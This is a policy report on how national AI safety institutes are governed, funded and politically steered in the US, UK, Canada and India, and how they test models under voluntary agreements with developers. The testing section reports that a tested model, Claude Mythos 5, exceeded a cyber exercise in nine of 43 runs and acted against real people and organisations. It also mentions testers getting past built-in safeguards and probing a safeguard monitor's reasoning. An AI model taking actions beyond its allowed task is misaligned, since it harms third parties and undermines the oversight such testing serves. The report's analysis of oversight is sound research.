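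Advice can still have some influence if the board publishes it and the director has to reply in public. Without those two rules, a minister can benefit from the board's prestige while ignoring its advice.

Some civil society groups want more than an advisory role. When India was planning its safety institute, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a non-profit in New Delhi, proposed a mixed body of officials, companies, experts and affected communities. Its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) asked for at least 20% of the places to go to civil society organisations, and for the labour, health and education ministries to join the technology ministry in the leadership. This would bring in people who see different harms, but their power would depend on the voting rule and on who picks the other members.

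### Counting votes on a mixed board

Suppose a governing board has 12 seats, three each for government, industry, academia and civil society. Each group votes together, and a motion needs seven votes. Two groups have only six votes, so it takes three groups to pass a motion.

The Banzhaf index measures a group's voting power by counting how often its vote is decisive. A group is decisive in a combination of groups that can pass a motion if its withdrawal would make the motion fail. Its power is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all groups.

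Any three of the board's four groups can pass a motion together, but if one of them withdraws, the remaining six votes are too few. There are four such combinations, and all three groups are decisive in each, which makes 12 decisive cases. When all four groups vote in favour, none is decisive, because the nine votes left after one withdraws are still enough. Each group is therefore decisive in three of the 12 cases and has 25% of the voting power.

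If the minister chooses the academics and picks people who always vote with government, the board has a bloc of six and two groups of three, even though each group has the same number of seats as before.

| Who votes for the motion | Votes | Result | Whose vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc and industry | 9 | Passes | Bloc, industry |
| Bloc and civil society | 9 | Passes | Bloc, civil society |
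| Bloc, industry and civil society | 12 | Passes | Bloc |
| Industry and civil society | 6 | Fails | – |
| Bloc alone | 6 | Fails | – |

The bloc accounts for three of the five decisive cases, which gives it 60% of the power. Industry and civil society account for one case each, or 20% of the power each. Both have lost a fifth of their power without losing a seat, while the minister's share has risen from 25% to 60%.

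The bloc can also block every motion, since a motion needs seven votes and the other members have only six. Under the original arrangement, any two groups could block a motion if they agreed. Now the minister can block one without persuading anyone. If the chair comes from the bloc and has a casting vote to break ties, the bloc can also pass motions alone.

The index is crude because it treats every combination of groups as equally likely and assumes that board members always vote with their group. The larger problem is that much of what matters never reaches a vote. Whoever writes the agenda and the papers influences what the board considers, and the board can't vote for a test that the director never proposed. Even a perfectly balanced board can't make a minister fund the test or a company hand over a model, so the allocation of seats alone doesn't secure independence.

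Letting academia, industry and civil society choose their own representatives would help an institute stay independent of government. A national academy of sciences could name the academics and a union federation could fill one of the civil society seats. That takes the choice away from the minister, although somebody still has to decide which organisations get to choose.

Even on a board that the minister hasn't packed, industry needs only one ally to block a motion, and that motion might be to test an industry member's own model.

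### Experts inside, interests outside

One solution is to keep interested parties off the deciding body but give them a formal way to present their views to it. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out such a design for the United Nations. Morse and Trager were at the AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University's Oxford Martin School. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write an annual report on AI. The committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could join, which is a sensible concession because few people have worked on frontier models.

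Two councils would advise the experts, one for industry and one for civil society. They would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft from an early stage. Each could add a footnote to the report if all its members agreed. The industry council would include small firms and companies that use AI as well as the large developers, so it would probably not agree on a footnote that suited only the large developers. Each of the committee's working groups could include up to three specialists with ties to industry.

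This arrangement lets companies share information and civil society report the harms it sees without giving either a vote. Readers can also see who said what, because a company's objection appears as a footnote under the council's name instead of as an unannounced change to the text. A national institute could adopt this part with little alteration, but the rule against government employment would need care because professors at public universities are state employees in many countries.

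The proposal protects less well against governments. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and could change the wording of the final report by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues argue that this would make governments take the report seriously. It might, but a national institute that gave ministers the same right would lose its editorial independence. In August 2025, the UN instead chose a single panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

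### Budgets and how long they last

| Country | Latest known funding | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over £100 million at the start; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | 2023 promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade; no period given for the new money |
| United States | $10–11 million for 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | One year at a time; a stopgap runs to 11 December 2026 |
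| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
| India | No separate figure in the headline budget of its parent programme | Depends on the parent programme |

The British institute has the most money. On top of the steady funding the government promised in 2023, the chancellor announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The prime minister who made the original promise has since lost office. His successors weren't bound by it, but they added to the money, which suggests the institute has support in more than one party.

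In the United States, Congress decides the institute's funding every year. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent by House members to the leaders of the appropriations committee, puts the institute's share for 2026 at $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. NIST's own figure, in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), is slightly higher at $11.0 million. The budget request for 2027 would raise this to $28.0 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The institute relies on those laboratories for measurement expertise.

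The administration also said that its aims for the extra $17 million included global adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Budget increases, like cuts, can steer an institute, because staff hired with money meant to promote American models will know which results would disappoint their funders.

The institute did not get the increase on time. When the financial year began on 1 October, Congress had passed none of the 12 spending bills and had kept agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The Senate vote was 90 to 6 and the House vote 370 to 48, according to the Harvard Office of Federal Relations' *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The delay was not intended to harm the institute, but it is hard to offer a scientist a three-year job with only ten weeks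 of funding in place.

Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, a small sum for a body that wants to test frontier models. CFG still counted the five-year guarantee in the institute's favour, because it lets managers hire and plan. It is much harder to tell from India's figures how much money its institute has. The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme to which the institute belongs, had 10,371.92 crore rupees in total and 551.75 crore for 2024–25 (a crore is ten million). That money also covers computing centres and support for start-ups, so a minister could expand the mission without giving the institute more money.

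### Who can threaten whom

| Source of money | Who can use it as a threat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant | Ministers and the legislature | Cut next year's money or tie it to a purpose |
| Multi-year settlement | Ministers and the treasury | Reopen it early, or hint at terms as renewal approaches |
| Compulsory industry levy | Whoever sets the rate; companies indirectly | Lower the rate; lobby or sue to have it lowered |
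| Opt-in industry fee | Each company | Leave |
| Endowment | Donors before the gift, trustees after it | Choose the first trustees; choose what to spend on |

Annual grants are the easiest form of funding for politicians to use as a threat, because the money stops unless they renew it. Cutting a multi-year settlement is harder because a minister has to break a public promise, though the pressure returns in the last year. Legislatures like annual grants for the control that institutes dislike, and they have a point, since an institute with guaranteed money can do poor work for years.

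A levy makes the companies that create the risk pay for examining it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects company auditors, has been funded this way since Congress set it up after the Enron scandal. Listed companies must pay its fee, so none of them can punish the board by withholding money. But the levy does not limit the government's control over appointments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the commission's new chairman.

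Companies can also give services instead of money. The British package of October 2026 included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The lab is separate from UK AISI and its job is to detect biological threats, so free access to good models makes sense. Still, the companies' contribution could be worth twice the government's, and the credits probably cost them much less to provide than their face value. A testing institute that accepted the same offer would have to consider whether the companies might withdraw the credits after an unfavourable report.

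### A clearinghouse between companies and auditors

AI companies currently test their own models or choose the outside firms that do, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and decide which auditor examines which company. Companies that opted in would pay it fees, which it would use to support the auditors.

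Garcia and Siegel Singh start from *Slaughter* and other Supreme Court rulings that have weakened independent agencies. They argue that if a president can dismiss the people who run a federal testing body, Congress should make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a president who could replace its leaders could influence which auditors it accredits and where it sends them. This is probably still less dangerous than direct control over test results, since several auditors would have to cooperate.

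An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for the central idea. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the old system to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

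The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assignment alone would have worked. The repeat measurements matter especially, but AI tests are harder to repeat. A technician can measure a chimney again, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model deceives its operators, and the company may have changed the model between tests. A clearinghouse would need to pay for some repeat tests and accept that they won't always settle the question.

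Experience in the United States suggests the politics would be difficult. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities. The final law only asked the regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it.

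The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan, because companies can stay out if they expect a bad result or leave after getting one. Joining would have to bring a benefit that companies can't easily do without, such as eligibility for government contracts. A compulsory fee would be simpler and fairer, though it would need more votes in Congress.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would give pooled money to an independent non-profit that takes advice from industry and civil society. This would distance the money from its contributors and help with the competition-law problems that can arise when rivals pay into a shared fund. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran. To qualify, assessors would need, among other things, a record of finding flaws in AI systems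 and good security of their own.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, if the audit standard covers only weapons and cyberattacks, a company can pass and advertise the result while its product treats some users unfairly. Civil society's role in setting audit standards may therefore matter more than its role in choosing the auditors.

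### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston that studies how air pollution affects health, has been funded jointly by government and industry since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates vehicle exhaust, pays about half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the other half. Before the institute existed, the agency and the companies distrusted each other's studies.

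Its founders kept both sponsors off the board. The first chair was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon as Watergate special prosecutor, and few people could suspect him of giving in to pressure. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and publishes its comments alongside them. The institute publishes every study it pays for, including those that find no effect, and it doesn't recommend regulations. The sponsors can comment on its research plans but can't veto findings.

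The institute's hardest test came from a study it had not commissioned. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on more than 8,000 adults in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The agency relied heavily on this Six Cities study, and on a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. The limits would cost industry billions of dollars. Companies and members of Congress demanded the raw data, and Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality.

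Harvard then asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which saw the confidential data under an agreement to protect it. The team compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported an increase of 28%, very close to the original figure. It also reported findings that the first researchers had not emphasised, including a greater risk for people with less education and, in the larger study, a link between sulphur dioxide and deaths.

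This worked because both sides had accepted the institute to judge the dispute long before they knew the result. Carmakers had helped to pay for it for 17 years by then, so they could hardly call it a tool of the regulator. The team also showed that outsiders can check a disputed result without making confidential data public. A safety institute needs to do something similar with a company's model.

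The reanalysis did not satisfy opponents of the air rules, who still couldn't see the data themselves, and in 2013 the House science committee issued a subpoena for it. Some environmentalists distrust the institute because it gets half its money from the industry it studies. They worry less that it falsifies results than that it asks for more research when regulators should be acting. In 1999, for example, one of its panels judged that the existing studies of railway workers were too weak to be used to estimate the cancer risk from diesel exhaust. The panel may well have been right, but a call for better evidence also suits companies that want regulation delayed.

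Two differences limit how far an AI safety institute can copy this arrangement. The carmakers pay as a group for research on pollution that all their vehicles produce, so a bad result doesn't single out one of them. A safety institute publishes findings about one company's model, and that company has good reason to resent paying for them. This is an argument for a compulsory levy, with shares that don't depend on results. The second difference is speed, since the reanalysis took about three years and an AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period.

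### Pay, secondments and jobs in industry

UK AISI pays well by civil service standards. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff from about £65,000 to £145,000, partly through special allowances. Pay for most US federal employees is capped a little below $200,000. The leading developers offer experienced researchers several times as much, much of it in shares. Public bodies still attract some good people, because the work is interesting and they think it matters, but many will stay for only a few years. CFG treated early hires from the companies as a sign of success, and noted that the American institute had Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of safety within 74 days.

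An institute can take people on secondment, which means they work for it temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. This suits academics, who often lose little by a year away. A secondee from a developer brings knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but still has a salary or a career that depends on the company. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, states and many non-profits lend staff to federal agencies, but it doesn't cover commercial companies. An institute that needs company engineers for a particular problem can have them explain how a system works without letting them score it or work on the report.

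Movement from institutes to companies is at least as important as movement the other way. According to Insurance Journal, the American institute reached its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release under Elizabeth Kelly. She joined Anthropic within months of leaving government. There is no sign that she did anything wrong, and officials who leave after a change of president need new jobs. But future directors will know that the companies they negotiate with are also the most likely employers for people with their skills, and this can affect how hard they push even if no company makes an offer.

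Shares create a more direct conflict. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the models. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, with an exception for small holdings in listed companies. The rule is harder to follow when the shares are in a private company, because the owner may be unable to sell them until the company allows it. A blind trust, in which a manager handles investments without telling the owner, doesn't solve this, because a researcher who puts in shares that can't be sold knows the trust still holds them. The practical answer is to sell before starting or, where this is impossible, to stay out of all work on that company and its main rivals, although staying out would exclude a director from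 most of the job.

Cooling-off rules limit what officials can do after they leave. In the United States, former officials may never represent an employer before the government on a specific matter they handled, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. They can still take the job and advise the company behind the scenes. British civil servants may need permission for a new post for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. For staff below the most senior ranks, their own department usually decides, and it is reluctant to confront someone who has already left.

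Longer bans would protect the institute's findings but make it harder to recruit. A young researcher willing to accept a third of the market salary may still refuse the job if it also means two years without work in the field. It seems better to make the rules strict about particular models and companies and lenient about careers in general. Staff could tell the institute as soon as they begin talking to a company about a job and stop work on that company's models the same day. New staff could avoid working on their former employer's models for a year. A full ban of six months or a year is reasonable for the director and the heads of testing, who can influence every result, provided the government keeps paying them during the ban.

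## Political direction in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2025

Since February 2025 the American and British governments have both renamed their institutes, changed what they work on and brought them closer to the head of government, all without needing a new law.

Every government has to set priorities for its institute, because no institute can test for everything. But a government interferes with findings if it changes a result, the wording of a report or its publication date because of what the result shows. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the minister would have made the same decision if the tests had come out the other way. Moving staff from work on bias to work on cyberattacks before anyone has results is setting a priority, even if it is a bad one, while holding back a report because it embarrasses a favoured company is interference.

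### A new mission in Washington

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute, however, had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

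Much of the work continued, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for weapons and cyber risks. But Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That seemed to leave less room for work on dangers that were then mostly theoretical, such as AI agents escaping their makers' control.

He also gave the centre work more related to competition between countries. It would compare American models with those of "adversary" states, look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in foreign models and track how widely people were adopting them. With other parts of NIST, it would "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

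Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the new centre in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as continuing the old one's core mission, with support from both parties. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both had a point, since the tests mostly continued but the government's reasons for wanting them changed.

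In September 2025 the centre published an early evaluation under its new mission, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security, and Lutnick said the evaluation showed that American AI dominates. The finding may have been sound, but a government can get flattering results even from honest testers by choosing what they compare.

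### Closer to the White House

In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This became public only in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information. The source was an unnamed senior Commerce official.

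Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns as director that same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then.

In June, between these two changes, a report emerged that the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing its assessments of what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributed this to several unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre did stop publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is much less certain who gave the order and for what reason.

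An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre's name changed a second time to match, from CAISI to CAISSI. This renaming probably means less than the first, because the order was about the government's vocabulary in general and the centre got no new mission.

A few days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

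On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official who was also unnamed, attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a need for the centre's leaders to be closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

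In an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials said that the centre's connection to the White House was informal and that its officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP also found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, while reports were mounting of AI agents that their makers could not control.

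The October and November reports describe slightly different arrangements. Three officials who move to the White House openly change employer, but it is harder to tell whom people work for when they stay on the Commerce Department's payroll and report informally to someone else. In that case, a congressional committee that summoned the Commerce Secretary to explain the centre's work might be questioning the wrong person.

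The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that the president had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. The renamings, Fall's resignation and the acting appointment are on the record, but every account of the centre's new ties to the White House comes from anonymous sources. Several of these sources, from inside and outside government, have described much the same trend to different reporters, which makes it fairly credible, though the details could be wrong.

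### Britain drops bias from the remit

Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

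The institute's criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also promised closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the intelligence community. By mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's website, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

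Kyle explained his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities that matter most for national security had grown steadily for 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias in AI. The letter also includes an unusually plain ministerial direction: "I have therefore instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. (Anyone can download an open model, while a closed one stays on its owner's computers.) Most independent testers would have welcomed that instruction, because it widened the range of models they could examine.

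He also insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the founding documents. In 2023 the department had listed biased outputs among the first subjects for testing, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

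The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the first objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still planned to address the harms it had cut from the agency's remit. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He argued that if government stops asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms will decide which data to use themselves, out of public view.

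The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, was more worried about the work the UK institute was taking on. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that it would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence. Such models have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to these systems being declared safe too early. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

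Kyle's announcement gave some grounds for this last demand. In the same press release, the government presented a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth, and included a friendly statement from the company's chief executive. A different unit, Sovereign AI, had made the agreement, but the same minister was responsible for both the partnership and the people testing Anthropic's models.

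Britain may also have renamed the institute for diplomatic reasons. It did so in the same week that it joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treated the new name as a sign that Britain was aligning with American policy. The timing fits that reading but doesn't prove it, and security had been a large part of the institute's work before Trump returned to office.

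The change has been narrower in practice than some critics feared. In 2026 the AI Security Institute was still presenting large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which is an effect on society. It has not given bias the same attention, and when an institute leaves a subject out of its remit, it produces no findings on that subject that anyone could suppress.

### The prime minister's AI Taskforce

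On 24 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to transform public services, spread the use of AI across the public sector and raise growth. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that in August the government chose Ollie Ilott, a former director of the safety institute, as the senior official in charge.

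The institute moved into the same central office and was mentioned in one sentence of the announcement. It isn't formally part of the Taskforce, but the two share a minister, and Jade Leung now holds a post in each.

The government said it had modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's vaccine supplies in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Vaccine Taskforce worked quickly because it had a single aim and the prime minister's backing. Unlike the AI Taskforce, it was separate from the body that judged safety. It sat in the business department, while the medicines regulator, an agency of the health department, decided whether the vaccines were safe.

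Four months after the move, the institute's closeness to the prime minister gave it a hearing that few public laboratories get. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The prime minister's office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). That afternoon Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees, that countries must agree to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

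This message was awkward for a government that wants the public sector to use much more AI, and Burnham deserves credit for publishing it. It also helped him because it supported the international agreement he was about to propose. The letter is dated Sunday and came out on Monday, the day of his speech, so the two offices had probably planned it together. A letter that contradicted the prime minister would be a better test of independence.

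### Six ways to steer an institute

| Lever | United States | United Kingdom | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed in 2025 and 2026 | Changed in 2025 | What recruits and partners think the body is for |
| Remit | Foreign rivals and American standards added | Bias and free speech removed; crime added | Which findings can exist |
| Reporting line | Reported informal line to the White House | Moved from the science department to the prime minister's office | Who hears results first and can object |
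| Vacancy | No permanent head since July 2026 | Interim director in mid-2026; two directors by November | Whether anyone has the standing to resist |
| Transfer of staff | Reported plan to move three senior officials | Whole institute moved | Where the expertise is |
| Silence | No new public reports on leading models | None known | What outsiders can check |

None of the six needs a change in the law in either country, because neither institute has a statute of its own.

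Governments tend to announce a new name or remit, which gives critics a chance to object, as they did in Britain. Other ways of influencing an institute attract less attention. A minister can leave a post vacant without making any decision, just by putting off the appointment. Not publishing reports is even less noticeable, because journalists have nothing to write about until somebody realises a report is missing. In the American case, about two months passed between the first news of the halt and the questions in Congress.

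The levers also reinforce one another. A permanent director with a reputation to protect might object if the White House asked for the centre's staff, or might resign and say why. An acting head is less likely to do either.

### The case for political control

Ministers have good arguments for setting an institute's priorities themselves. The institute spends public money, and its scientists have no special authority to decide whether weapons matter more than discrimination. Even if ministers choose badly, it seems better for them to make that choice than for the institute's director to make it, because voters can remove a government but not a director.

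Closeness to government also brings benefits, such as the British institute's work with defence and intelligence bodies. The chancellor gave the institute extra money three months after it moved to the centre of government. The move may have helped secure that money, though the timing doesn't prove it.

The American centre has had much less attention. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give it more. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American news coverage, reports that when the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, a programme to coordinate the handling of cybersecurity flaws, it included the Commerce Department but did not list the centre among the participants. Given that omission, the centre might well gain from having its leaders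 work close to White House officials. Some people told the Associated Press they hoped this would bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

These arguments justify political control that the public can see, because voters can't hold ministers to account at an election for an arrangement they have never heard of. Kyle told Parliament in writing what he had instructed the institute to do, so Onwurah and her committee could challenge him. Nobody in the American government has said officially whom the centre's staff now answer to.

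### Has anyone altered a finding?

There is no sign of it in Britain. Ministers have changed the AI Security Institute's subjects, partners and place in government, and once told it which models to test, but the institute still publishes results about named models. It recently found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding was presumably unwelcome to the government, which has signed partnerships with the American companies that make the closed models.

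The American case is harder to judge. Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but no one has publicly alleged that an official rewrote a result.

The reported order to stop publishing comes closest to interference, but whether it counts depends on the reason for it. If the administration decided in advance that any detailed account of what models can do would help attackers or foreign rivals, it adopted a very broad secrecy policy that would have covered flattering results too. If it acted because particular results were unwelcome, that was interference. The evidence so far doesn't show which happened. Either way, the centre has lost some of its independence from government, because it can't publish without permission. The halt would also hide any other interference, since outsiders can't compare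 what the testers wrote with what officials did about it.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out more about the government's voluntary arrangements for testing models, and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal letter came from the office of Sean Cairncross, one of the two men the centre's senior officials would reportedly answer to.

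## Working with AI companies without depending on them

Protect Democracy asked about testing arrangements, which matter because British and American testers can see unreleased models only if the companies agree. Outsiders know the terms of these arrangements mainly from short announcements and the companies' own accounts.

### How a voluntary test works

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after release and join it in research on how to test them. The institute would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. UK AISI's access dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release.

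A test begins when a company offers a model. The company normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the institute's staff send it questions and tasks. For some tests it also switches off safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try. OpenAI has said it also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, so that they could find weak points faster.

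When an institute tests a company's model, the institute sets the tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off. The testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately given it internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Agreements between institutes and companies should settle in advance who is responsible if a company's model harms third parties during a government test.

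An institute gives its results to the company first, if possible while the company still has time to fix the model. That time can be short. The UK and US institutes warned that they had limited time and resources when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Ministers and security agencies may also see the results. The public sees them last, and may see only part of them, because an agreement can let the company ask for redactions.

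Leaving is easy, since a company can simply not offer its next model.

UK AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, adds joint research to the testing. The company promised to share models, data and ideas, and the two planned to publish together. They chose to study how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, how a model can harm people's wellbeing while correctly following instructions, and how AI might change the economy. These are good subjects, and the second continues some of the work on society that ministers had played down. But co-authors have to agree on what they publish, and people who have spent a year writing a paper together find it harder to criticise each other's work. The institute should at least use different staff for the research and for testing the company's models.

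### Routes to capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on regulatory capture, thought people diagnose capture too easily. By their standard, a critic has to show that an agency's decision went against the public interest and that the industry acted to bring it about, not just that the industry liked it. Nobody has shown this for an AI safety institute, but the conditions for capture exist.

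| Route | How it would work | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | The institute softens findings so that it can see the next model | Companies have withheld models; no known case of a softened finding |
| Control of what is on offer | The company offers only the models, versions or dates that suit it | Good: MPs reported missing access in 2024, and a company withheld a model in 2026 |
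| Borrowed methods | The institute adopts the companies' view of which risks matter and how to measure them | Indirect: similar lists of risks, joint research |
| The government's business interests | Ministers who want investment from a company discourage criticism of it | Partnerships exist; no known interference with a test |
| Jobs and money | Staff hope to work for a company, or the institute relies on its contributions | Moves to companies happen; no proven effect on a result |

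It is hard to tell whether testers tone down their reports for fear of losing access, because such changes leave no trace. The limited evidence suggests that they do not. In 2024 the American and British institutes reported that they could routinely get past the built-in safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2026 UK AISI published the account of Mythos 5's behaviour, which embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic.

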